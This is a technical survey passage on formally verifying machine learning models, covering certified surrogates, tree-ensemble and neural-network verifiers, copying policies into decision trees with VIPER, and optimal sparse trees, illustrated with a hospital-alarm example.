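A solver that can prove a surrogate g equivalent to the original model f can usually check the property on f itself. If this circularity objection is right, certified surrogates are sound but often unnecessary.

The design of some tools supports the objection. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, present Veritas, which treats comparing two models and checking one model as the same problem. It looks for inputs x₁ and x₂ that make

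T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁)

as large as possible, where T₁ and T₂ are the scores of two tree ensembles and the user can restrict the inputs. To find out how far f's score can rise above a surrogate's, the user enters the surrogate as T₁ and f as T₂ and requires x₁ = x₂. To check a safety rule on f alone, the user replaces T₁ with a model that always outputs zero. This search involves fewer trees than the comparison, so it should normally be easier.

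### When an equivalent surrogate saves work

Suppose that checking one property costs c_f on the original and c_g on the surrogate, and that proving equivalence costs e. For k properties, the direct route costs k·c_f and the surrogate route costs e + k·c_g. If c_f is the larger of the two, the surrogate saves work only when

k > e / (c_f − c_g).

An equivalence check requires verifying one safety rule on f for each of the surrogate's m leaves. If each rule takes about as much computation as a typical property, and checks on the surrogate take almost none, the equivalence check saves computation only when there are more than about m properties to verify. For the 39-leaf tree that reproduces a credit-risk forest, the threshold is about 39. The six clinical safety rules that Gisolfi checked would be too few to justify the equivalence check, but a hospital that wants a robustness proof for every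 new patient would soon have enough.

A surrogate can also help people who do not know what to specify. Few people would think to ask whether a model diagnoses meningitis in every rural patient over five, but someone who reads the model's rule may notice this at once. A rough surrogate can also prompt such questions, but only an equivalent one is certain to include the faulty branch.

### Verifying tree ensembles directly

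An ensemble of B trees of depth d can have up to 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves, as Bride, Hóu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Silas*. Ten trees of depth 3 can have about a billion combinations. For 25 trees of depth 20, the number has 151 digits.

Most of these combinations are impossible, because no input can have an oxygen level below 80 per cent in one tree and above 90 per cent in another. VoTE, a tool that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) present in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, follows the paths through one tree after another and drops a combination as soon as no input can produce it. Each remaining combination corresponds to a region of inputs on which the ensemble's output is constant, so the tool checks the property only once per region. A quicker technique first computes loose bounds on the output, and the full enumeration is needed only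 if those bounds do not show whether the property holds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the method practical for up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20 if the data had few features.

Bride and colleagues avoid the combinations by checking each tree separately. If every tree satisfies a specification that sets one condition for positive predictions and another for negative ones, the ensemble satisfies it too, because at least one tree must output the same label as the ensemble. The trees can be checked in parallel, which makes the method suitable for very large ensembles.

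Checking the trees separately can fail to prove a true property, because an ensemble can satisfy a rule that some of its trees break. The hospital alarm, which sounds when at least two of three signs are present, is equivalent to a majority vote of three one-question trees. One votes for the alarm when oxygen is low, one when the pulse is fast and one when the patient has a fever. The ensemble satisfies the rule "low oxygen with a fast pulse triggers the alarm", but the fever tree breaks it by voting against the alarm when a patient has low oxygen and a fast pulse but no fever.

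### Turning votes into a logical formula

Gisolfi's Tree Ensemble Accreditor, or TEA, handles the whole ensemble at once. It writes the trees, the votes and the property as a single Boolean formula, which contains only true/false variables, and passes it to a standard solver. The formula has these parts:

- **Thresholds.** One variable for each threshold is true when the feature is at or below it. Extra clauses keep the thresholds in order, so that an oxygen level of at most 85 per cent is also at most 90 per cent.
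- **Paths.** One variable for each node is true when the input reaches that node. Every input reaches the root. It reaches a left child exactly when it reaches the parent and the parent's threshold variable is true, and a right child when that variable is false.
- **Votes.** The leaf that the input reaches determines the tree's vote.
- **Counting.** For each label, a variable S(j, m) is true when at least j of the first m trees vote for that label.
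- **Output.** Further clauses make the label with the most votes the ensemble's prediction.
- **The negated property.** The last clauses require the input to break the property.

The counting variables follow a simple rule. At least j of the first m trees vote for a label if at least j of the first m − 1 trees already do, or if j − 1 of them do and tree m adds its vote:

S(j, m) ⇔ S(j, m − 1) or (tree m votes for the label and S(j − 1, m − 1)).

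One rule for the three-tree alarm is that low oxygen with a fast pulse triggers it. An alarm needs two votes, so the negated rule makes low oxygen and fast pulse true and S(2, 3) false. The oxygen tree votes for the alarm, which makes S(1, 1) true. The pulse tree also votes for it, which makes S(2, 2) and therefore S(2, 3) true. This contradicts the negated rule, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the rule holds for every patient.

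For the rule "low oxygen always triggers the alarm", the formula fixes only the oxygen variable and again makes S(2, 3) false. The solver can satisfy it by choosing a normal pulse and no fever, which gives a counterexample. With real-valued features, the threshold variables in such an assignment describe a box of inputs that all break the property. A developer can forbid this box and run the solver again to find the next counterexample, repeating this until none remain.

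A tree can be translated into a Boolean formula because it compares one feature at a time with a threshold. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, and a Boolean formula cannot express this multiplication efficiently, so Gisolfi restricts TEA to trees.

### How far the method scales

Gisolfi compared TEA with VoTE on forests that use six features to predict whether two vehicles will collide. For each of 3,000 test cases, the tools had to check whether the prediction could change if every feature moved by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough because he took VoTE's times from Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani and trained his own forests with the same settings.

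| Trees | Maximum depth | TEA, seconds for all cases | VoTE, seconds for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 53 | 56 |
| 25 | 10 | 133 | 286 |
| 20 | 15 | 502 | 273 |
| 25 | 15 | 1,145 | 1,651 |
| 20 | 20 | 965 | 367 |
| 25 | 20 | 1,950 | 2,520 |

VoTE was faster on the two deeper forests of 20 trees, and TEA was faster on all the forests of 25. The tools differed more in how quickly their running times grew than in the times themselves. Adding five trees multiplied VoTE's time by 5 to 7, but TEA's by only 2 to 2.5.

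The gap is wider for data with many features. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, VoTE could only consider changes within a 5-by-5-pixel window, while TEA let every pixel change by one step of brightness. For the largest forest, with 25 trees of depth 20, TEA took about 39 hours of processor time to check 10,500 images, or 13 seconds per image.

Gisolfi also used TEA on a forest that screens vehicles for dangerous radioactive material at US ports of entry. The data had more than 300 features, and TEA completed over a million robustness checks in two and a half hours on 88 processors. No check took the solver more than about a quarter of a second, and most of the time went into writing the formulas. The physicists who built the screening system wanted to know whether a smuggler could escape detection by choosing a different vehicle. When TEA varied only the vehicle's characteristics,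 the predictions of three of six candidate models stayed the same for all of the more than 100,000 samples. The predictions of the other three stayed the same for at least 99.95 per cent of samples. All six models were about 98.6 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known comparison between trees and neural networks concerns ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original system is a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and engineers have tried to replace it with something smaller. Earlier researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table and checked them with Reluplex, an early network verifier. Gisolfi generated a similar table with public code, fitted decision trees to it, and reran Reluplex on networks trained on the same table.

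He checked eight properties, one of which requires that the system never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex exceeded a 12-hour limit on two properties and took between one minute and almost six hours on the others. TEA took between 4 seconds and 5 minutes on each. On the six that both tools settled, TEA was between 5 and about 2,500 times faster.

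A model that can be checked quickly may still fail the check. The trees reproduced the table perfectly but violated five of the eight properties. The networks were 99.67 per cent accurate and violated five of the six properties on which Reluplex finished.

The speed-up was also measured against Reluplex, which dates from 2017, and verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Gisolfi let the trees grow until they matched the table exactly, so they are probably far too large for anyone to read. They were easy to verify because each leaf has a constant output, not because people could follow them.

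### Bounds when an exact answer is out of reach

Finding a counterexample in a tree ensemble is an NP-complete problem, so some searches will not finish. Veritas provides upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's score even if the user stops it early. It builds combinations of leaves by choosing one from each tree in turn. For an unfinished combination, it adds the scores of the leaves chosen so far to the highest score each remaining tree could contribute. No input that fits the combination can score more than this total, so the largest total among the open combinations is an upper bound. Finished combinations correspond to real inputs, so the highest-scoring one gives a lower bound.

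Suppose an ensemble raises an alarm when its score is above zero, and a developer wants to prove that it never does so in some region of the input space. If the upper bound on the score in that region falls to −0.2, the property holds, even if the search has not found the exact maximum. If the search finds an input in the region with a score of 0.1, that input is a counterexample. If the upper bound is 0.3 and the highest score found so far is −0.1, the question remains open, but the developer knows that the score can exceed the threshold by at most 0.3.

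### Neural networks

Each unit in a ReLU network has two modes, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes. Modern verifiers therefore begin by computing bounds. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, encloses each layer's outputs between linear functions of its inputs and carries these bounds through to the final scores. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem, for example by treating a unit's two modes separately, and computes tighter bounds for each part. Graphics processors can work on many parts at once.

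Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. α,β-CROWN came first among seven ranked tools in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and won again in 2026 against twelve others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 instances on 553 networks. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged about two and a half minutes. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was written in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

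ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller benchmarks. The 2026 competition included 186 instances on ACAS Xu's 45 networks, with a limit of six hours for all of them together. In Gisolfi's experiment, Reluplex had twelve hours for a single property. An image classifier with 138 million parameters was among the largest networks in the competition.

A large parameter count can make a proof seem to cover more than it does. Some of the properties for the large image classifier allow only a single pixel to change, and there are just 18 instances for that classifier. The competition's image-recognition transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers made them shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify. The properties for these transformers let each pixel change by 1/255 of its range. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, but their properties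 cover large regions, such as every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark to give the best tool 100, even if it solved only a few instances, so a tool's rank does not show what share of instances it solved. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

Counterexamples are easier for others to check than reports that a property holds. The competition's organisers confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they do not require proof for the other kind of answer. A report that a property holds counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, which discourages guessing but does not rule out errors. One competitor, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box and reports that a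 property holds when sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. A hospital that requires a certificate would need stronger evidence than a competition entry provides.

One benchmark brings back the circularity objection. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its designers approximated the network with a set of linear models, each valid in one region. The task is to prove that the network's output y satisfies

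Ax + b + u₁ ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u₂

for every input x in the region, where Ax + b is the linear model and u₁ and u₂ set the margin of error. This is a certificate for a surrogate, and the tools that can provide it are the same ones that check safety properties on networks directly. The linear models are worth certifying if engineers will use them repeatedly in later calculations.

### Reading a proof off a small tree

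Suppose an alarm sounds if oxygen is low, or if the pulse is fast and the patient has a fever. As a decision tree, this rule has four leaves.

| Path to the leaf | Inputs covered | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 4 | Alarm |
| Normal oxygen, normal pulse | 2 | No alarm |
| Normal oxygen, fast pulse, fever | 1 | Alarm |
| Normal oxygen, fast pulse, no fever | 1 | No alarm |

To verify that low oxygen always triggers this alarm, a nurse only has to check the leaves that a patient with low oxygen can reach. There is one, and its output is "alarm", so the property holds. The rule "fever always triggers the alarm" fails, because one of the three leaves that a patient with a fever can reach does not trigger it. A patient with a fever, normal oxygen and a normal pulse reaches that leaf.

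Checking a property that compares two patients means examining pairs of leaves. Two patients who differ only in fever receive different outputs only if one reaches the third leaf and the other the fourth. Fever therefore affects the output only when oxygen is normal and the pulse is fast.

The same method works when the features are real numbers and the domain is infinite. A tree with L leaves needs at most L checks for a safety rule, and each check only tests whether two boxes overlap. For properties of pairs, the number of checks grows with L². A computer can easily verify even a tree with 1,000 leaves.

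### Distance from a trusted model

Wei and colleagues show what such structure saves when computing the largest deviation of a model f from a trusted reference model f₀ on a domain C:

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C.

If both models are trees, their scores are constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. If f has L leaves and f₀ has L₀, there are at most L·L₀ such overlaps, so trees with 20 and 10 leaves need at most 200 comparisons for an exact answer. If f is instead an ensemble of ten trees with 20 leaves each, and f₀ still has 10 leaves, there can be up to 20¹⁰ × 10 combinations of leaves, or about 100 trillion.

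Additive models are also easy to handle. Their score is a sum of separate contributions,

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

which a fixed increasing function may then convert into a probability. If each feature can vary independently, the highest possible sum is the sum of the highest contributions. For 30 features with ten possible values each, this requires looking up 300 numbers, although there are 10³⁰ different inputs. If the reference model is a tree, f₀ is constant within each leaf, so it is enough to find the highest and lowest value of f there. Wei and colleagues thus reduce the problem to 2L₀ simple searches, each with a cost that grows only linearly with the number of features.

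The original hospital alarm is an additive model that counts signs and sounds when the count reaches two. If a patient has low oxygen and a fast pulse, the count is at least 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the alarm always sounds. If only low oxygen is guaranteed, the count can be as low as 1, so a patient with no other sign is a counterexample to the claim that the alarm always sounds.

This shortcut depends on the shape of the domain. If systolic blood pressure must exceed diastolic, the most extreme contributions may together describe a patient who cannot exist. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it may be too high. Wei and colleagues can include such constraints for linear models, because a linear function can still be maximised efficiently over a convex domain.

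For tree ensembles, a search adapted from Veritas gives upper and lower bounds on how far the ensemble can deviate from a reference model. On census income data, the upper bound on a random forest's deviation from a reference tree fell as the forest grew, possibly because averaging over more trees makes the forest smoother. A larger forest may therefore be harder to verify exactly even though its largest deviation is no greater.

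Wei and colleagues find that when one model is a black box that can only be queried, there is no general gain from the other being interpretable. The guaranteed rate at which queries approach the maximum deviation between the two models is the same as for two black boxes, because the black box's output may change abruptly anywhere. An interpretable surrogate therefore does not make it easier to certify how closely it matches a secret classifier.

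### A mortgage example

Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with American mortgage data. In their scenario, experts have approved a decision tree for deciding applications, and the lender is considering replacing it with an additive model. The additive model has a separate curve for each feature, so the maximum deviation can be computed exactly.

Compared with the tree, the additive model raises the predicted probability of approval most for applicants whose debts are too high for their income. The tree gives a low probability to anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 52 per cent. In the additive model, requesting a preapproval counts strongly in an applicant's favour and can outweigh a high ratio. An expert might conclude that the tree is right and the additive model is dangerous.

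The tree's probability of approval exceeds the additive model's by the most in a leaf where the tree assigns everyone 65.2 per cent. Once the domain extends far enough beyond the test applicants, the largest difference in that leaf is for an applicant who earns at most $28,500, has a debt-to-income ratio of 52 per cent and wants to borrow slightly more than the property is worth. The additive model gives this applicant a much lower probability, and in this case an expert might prefer its prediction to the tree's.

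The search can also reveal faults that nobody had thought to specify. On the census data, the largest deviations between another additive model and its reference tree involved capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The additive model's curve dips in that range, which is odd because people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. Wei and colleagues consider the dip a possible artefact that deserves investigation. A developer could also find it by inspecting the curve, but the search narrows down which of the many curves to inspect.

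### Where a readable model is still hard to verify

The cost of checking one safety rule over a box of inputs depends on the class of model:

| Model | Cost of checking the rule |
|---|---|
| Single tree with L leaves | At most L checks |
| Additive model with n features | n one-dimensional searches |
| Tree ensemble | Finding a counterexample is NP-complete |
| ReLU network | Finding a counterexample is NP-complete |

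These are worst cases, and the experiments with TEA show that many ensembles are manageable. A readable model can also be hard to verify. For example, a model might sound an alarm whenever at least one rule on a list applies, where each rule requires three conditions to hold. To find an input that does not trigger the alarm, a solver has to choose one condition to violate in every rule, which is the 3-SAT problem again. Ten rules allow at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 choices, which a computer can try in a moment. A hundred rules allow up to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ choices, although each rule is still easy to read.

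Verification is harder when a model's outputs affect its later inputs. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al.) studies systems controlled by a decision tree. At regular intervals, the tree reads the system's state and chooses an action, which changes the state until the next reading. Verifying such a system means checking whether it will reach its goal without ever entering an unsafe state. Anyone can read from the tree which action it chooses in a given state, but not where a long sequence of actions will lead.

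Schilling and colleagues prove that this problem is undecidable if there is no time limit, which means that no algorithm can solve it correctly for every such system. Their proof covers even the simplest dynamics, in which the action alone determines the state's speed and direction. Such systems can imitate any computer program, so a general method for verifying them would also determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

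With a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. One reason is that a set of possible states may overlap several of the tree's boxes, and the analysis then has to split the set and follow each part separately. A tree with four leaves can produce up to 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) parts after 30 decisions.

Some systems can still be practical to verify. Schilling and colleagues trained trees to imitate neural networks on four control tasks and verified each tree on a laptop in less than seven minutes. The largest tree had 177 nodes and steered a simulated quadrotor drone through a corridor. Other researchers had verified the network that this tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. For a tree that balances a pole on a cart, the set of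 reachable states stopped growing, which proved that the pole would stay up forever. These proofs cover only the trees, so an engineer who wants to rely on a proof has to use the tree to control the system.

In this setting, trees also have a disadvantage. A network usually chooses similar actions in similar states, so nearby states tend to stay together, whereas a tree may choose very different actions on either side of a threshold. Schilling and colleagues found that how hard a tree was to verify depended less on its size than on how often the set of reachable states crossed a threshold. In a preliminary attempt, they could not verify a tree for the cart when the pole started hanging downward.

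## Deploying an interpretable model, copied from a black box or learned from data

If a hospital uses a decision tree to raise alarms, a proof about the tree is a proof about the system in use, and the hospital needs no proof about any other model. This is true whether developers copied the tree from a neural network or fitted it to patient records.

### Explaining a model and replacing it

The alarm's first surrogate, g, which sounds exactly when oxygen is low, is misleading as an explanation of the original model, f. But if the hospital replaces f with g, the proof that low oxygen always triggers the alarm applies to the alarm on the ward. For a patient with a fast pulse, a fever and normal oxygen, f would sound and g would not. Once g is in use, its silence may be a medical mistake, and doctors have to judge it by what such patients need, regardless of what f would have done.

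In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) propose debugging a model by examining a decision tree extracted from it, then deploying the original model "so that performance is not sacrificed". Anyone who does this still has to show that the original model shares the tree's properties.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained neural networks to steer teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. They then fitted decision trees that agree with the networks on 97.9 per cent of held-out decisions. For the trees, they used a model checker, a program that computes how likely events are in a system of states and transitions. The computed chance of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below their limit of 1 per cent. To carry the results over to the networks,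 they ran simulations of the networks, in which the frequencies of events differed from the computed probabilities by less than 0.6 percentage points. These simulations are a statistical test of the networks that they could have run without any trees.

If the trees themselves controlled the drones, this last step would be unnecessary. Another gap would remain, because the model checker's input describes each drone's neighbours using probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that provably conservative bounds would require a different technique.

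A deployed tree does not need a proof that it is equivalent to the black box, whether it was copied from the black box or learned from records. The choice between copying and learning directly therefore depends on which gives the better model for the task.

### How VIPER copies a policy

The best-known method for copying a network into a tree and deploying the tree comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The program learns a policy, a rule that maps each state of the system to an action. When there are finitely many actions, a policy is a classifier with states as inputs and actions as labels. In the video game Pong, for example, a state can consist of seven numbers describing the ball and the player's paddle, and the labels are "up", "down" and "stay".

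No dataset lists the right action for every state, so a developer cannot fit a tree to true labels in the usual way. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, obtain labels from a trained network instead. Recording the network's own games is not enough. A tree trained on those records will sooner or later make a mistake, reach a state that the network never visited, and have nothing to go on there. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore trains the tree on the states that the tree itself reaches:

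1. The network plays several games, and the algorithm records every state together with the network's action.
2. The algorithm gives each recorded state a weight that reflects how costly a mistake would be there.
3. It draws a training set from the records, picking states with probability proportional to their weights, and fits a tree with CART, a standard method that chooses one split at a time.
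4. The new tree plays the next games. For every state it reaches, the algorithm records the action that the network would have taken.
5. The algorithm adds these records to the old ones and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own action. The weight is the most expected reward that a single mistake can lose. In the cart-pole task, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a wrong push when the pole is about to fall may lose all the remaining reward. When the pole is upright and still, the next push can correct the mistake, so the weight is close to zero.

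An example in the paper shows why agreement with the network is, on its own, a poor guide to how well a copy performs. The network moves left along a row of states and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of T. One candidate copy always moves left. It agrees with the network in every state except the one where the network turns off, but it earns nothing. Another candidate always moves right and disagrees with the network almost everywhere, but it collects a different reward that is less than one point below T. Ranking the two by fidelity would put the first far ahead of the second.

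### Verifying and repairing the copied trees

For Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that averaged the maximum score of 21 over 50 games, matching the network. Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. Bastani and colleagues then computed how far the state could change before the tree's action changed, which took less than three seconds for each of five states. On a network trained for the same game, the verifier Reluplex took 12 seconds to 11 minutes for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

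They could not prove that the Atari tree never loses because they had no exact model of the game, so they built a simpler version for the proof, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

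The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so it would have been spurious if the network had remained in use. But the tree was going to play the game, so the fault was real and had to be repaired. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the affected region. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses, provided that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves fast enough vertically. Making the paddle one unit longer also solved the problem. The first repair deliberately changed some of the decisions copied from the network, which does no harm when the tree replaces the network. The researchers note that they cannot know whether the network has other counterexamples.

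For cart-pole, a tree with a single question earned the maximum reward. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. A proof about any controller needs a model of its surroundings, and the general problem is undecidable without a time limit. The researchers also wanted a stable tree, one that always returns the system to its target state from nearby states. Neither the network nor its copy was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall, so they had to copy a controller based on classical control theory instead.

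Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, object that nobody has proved extracted trees equivalent to their networks, so verification results are only probably and approximately correct. This objection is sound when the network stays in use, but it does not affect a tree that replaces the network. To make the policy easy to verify from the start, they divide the states into boxes and train a network that outputs one linear rule for each box. After training, they read off the rules, which are equivalent to the network by construction. Verifying these rules is up to 438 times faster than verifying ordinary networks. These policies choose continuous actions, so they are not classifiers, but the same principle applies.

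A copied tree can be easy to verify but hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER grows trees with many nodes, and that people cannot work through the deep ones themselves. For engineers who need only a proof, a deep tree is a good replacement for the black box, but it is not an interpretable model.

### Learning the best small tree from labels

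A hospital with labelled records can do without a teacher. The usual method, CART, picks whichever question looks best at each step and never revises it, so a poor first question may take many later ones to correct. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, search instead for the best tree overall. Their algorithm, OSDT, handles yes/no features and two labels, and minimises

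R = (share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves).

With λ = 0.005, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. Finding the best tree is difficult because, with ten features, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ candidate trees of depth four or less.

OSDT uses branch and bound, a technique that discards large groups of candidates without examining each one. It builds trees step by step and marks some leaves as fixed, while the others may still be split. The mistakes in the fixed leaves will remain in every tree that grows from this one, and the number of leaves can only rise. So every such tree has an objective of at least

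b = (share of examples misclassified by the fixed leaves) + λ × (current number of leaves).

If b is no lower than the best objective found so far, the algorithm can discard the partial tree and every tree that extends it.

Suppose a hospital sets λ = 0.02, and a tree that splits only on oxygen misclassifies 10 per cent of past patients. Its objective is 0.10 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.14. Another partial tree splits first on fever and fixes the leaf "no fever, no alarm". If this leaf alone misclassifies 12 per cent of all patients, then b = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, and no way of splitting the other leaf can bring the objective below 0.14. If the fixed leaf misclassifies only 9 per cent, b is 0.13. But splitting the other leaf adds at least 0.02, for a total of at least 0.15, so the algorithm can still rule out every larger tree that keeps this leaf.

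Further bounds follow from the penalty. Undoing a split that produced two leaves lowers the penalty by λ. The merged leaf takes the majority label, so it misclassifies at most half of its examples. Every split in an optimal tree must therefore apply to at least a share 2λ of the training data, or undoing it would improve the objective. Similarly, each leaf must classify at least a share λ correctly. Another bound uses examples with identical features but different labels. Any tree must misclassify the minority among them, so the algorithm can add these unavoidable mistakes to b for leaves not yet fixed. According to Hu and colleagues, this bound and the one-split lookahead bound were by far the most effective, shortening the search at least a hundredfold.

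When every remaining partial tree has a bound at or above the best objective, the best tree found is provably optimal. If the user stops the search early, the lowest remaining bound shows how much improvement is still possible.

On data about 7,215 people in Florida, the optimal tree for λ = 0.005 predicts with 66.9 per cent accuracy who will be arrested again within two years. On an artificial benchmark, OSDT found a tree that was 100 per cent accurate, while an earlier method restricted to complete trees reached 91 per cent. The search also showed that existing methods often come close to the optimum. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which globally optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones.

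In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of features, and later work has concentrated on speed. The method in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) optimises the upper levels of the tree and uses greedy splits near the leaves. This makes the search much faster, but the resulting tree is no longer guaranteed to be exactly optimal.

### An optimal tree can be unsafe

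The certificate of optimality shows only that no other tree scores better on the training objective, which balances training error against size. It does not show whether the tree follows any safety rule.

The penalty on leaves can make a tree less safe. With λ = 0.005 and 7,215 training examples, every leaf must classify at least 37 examples correctly, and every split must cover at least 73. If one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous combination of signs, no optimal tree will have a leaf for that combination alone. The tree will classify these patients like the more numerous ones who share most of their signs. A solver can find the resulting safety violation at once because the tree is small, but the developer then has to change the tree.

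### Building a property into training

One way to avoid the problem is to search only among models that have the required property. Vidal and Ferry list support for such constraints among the advantages of global optimisation. A branch-and-bound search can also use a safety rule to discard candidates. For example, if low oxygen must always trigger the alarm but a patient with low oxygen can reach a fixed "no alarm" leaf, every tree that keeps that leaf breaks the rule.

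The resulting tree satisfies the rule on the whole domain, including inputs that never occur in the records. Some of the other bounds have to change, because merging two leaves may break the rule. The best permitted tree may therefore contain a leaf for a rare and dangerous combination that an unconstrained search would have merged with its neighbours. The constraint cannot improve the training objective. A developer who solves the problem to optimality with and without the rule knows exactly how much the rule worsens the objective. If the best unconstrained tree has an objective of 0.12 and the best permitted one 0.14, the rule worsens it by 0.02.

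Constraints are especially simple for scoring systems such as the original hospital alarm, which assign each feature a small whole number of points and compare the total with a threshold. Intensive care units use a much longer one, APACHE III, to estimate the risk of death. A method called SLIM, which Ustun and Rudin published in 2016, finds the points that minimise the training error plus a penalty for every feature used. If no feature can have negative points, the rule "low oxygen with a fast pulse triggers the alarm" becomes

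(points for low oxygen) + (points for fast pulse) ≥ threshold,

which a solver can add to the problem directly. In an additive model, a developer can require, for instance, that the curve for oxygen never lowers the predicted risk as oxygen falls.

The scope of the guarantee depends on the property. A decision tree with no question about sex gives the same label to any two people who differ only in sex. A developer can also require that a model approve men and women at similar rates, but training enforces this only on the training data. In a new population, the rates may diverge because combinations of features that the model treats differently may become more common in one group.

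### A faithful copy can predict badly

Developers want a surrogate that explains a black box to match its predictions, but a surrogate that replaces the black box has to predict real outcomes accurately. *Faithful to What?* shows how far these aims can diverge. It studies regression, where models predict numbers, and measures success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

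On data about medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate matched a neural network's predictions with an R² of 0.92.

| Model | R² for the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The two linear models have the same form and are equally easy to verify. An insurer who wanted a linear model would have done better to learn it directly from the data than to copy the network.

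The gap is surprisingly large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same population, the surrogate's extra error would equal the part of the network's error that a linear model could have predicted. The extra error is 0.11 of the variance in costs, and the network's total error is 0.13. So either the network made large mistakes that a linear correction would have removed, or the fits did not meet those conditions. A better network might have narrowed the gap. The result shows that a faithful copy can predict worse than a direct fit, but one dataset is not enough to tell how often this happens.

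Another experiment in the study tested what happens when the population changes. The network learned to predict California house values using data from the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and a linear surrogate was fitted to imitate it. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about the same in the middle range and the top tenth, with an R² of about 0.65. However, its root-mean-square error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the top tenth. In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289, yet the surrogate's error was only 0.128 higher than the network's. Fidelity was therefore a poor guide in this experiment to where the surrogate could safely replace the network.

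Sometimes neither method can succeed. When the true relation was a wave-like curve, the network reached an R² of 0.98, but the surrogate and the directly trained linear model both scored about zero.

### What a teacher can add

With unlimited true labels and a perfect training algorithm, direct training would find the best model in a given class, so no copy in that class could beat it. Real datasets are small and noisy, however, and most training algorithms are greedy. A teacher that has learned the task well can help with all three problems.

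The main advantage of copying a black box is that the black box can label as many inputs as the developer wants. This helps when the copy is a decision tree, because every split divides the remaining data and the lower levels quickly run out of real examples. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues compared two tree copies of a cart-pole policy, each limited to 31 nodes. One learned only from the states in the training set, and the other from a large number of newly generated states. The first agreed with the original policy on 83.8 per cent of test states and earned a reward of 35.6 out of a possible 200. The second agreed on 86.8 per cent and earned 190. Both trees are copies, so the experiment shows the value of additional labelled inputs but does not compare copying with learning from true labels. It also adds to the evidence that models with similar fidelity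 can differ greatly in performance.

A teacher can also reduce noise in the labels. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients with certain signs need a doctor, and a leaf contains three such patients. There is a 22 per cent chance that at most one of them needed a doctor, which makes the majority label wrong. A teacher that has learned from many similar patients may estimate the risk at close to 70 per cent and so give the right label. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) builds on this idea by training trees on a teacher's probabilities instead of plain labels.

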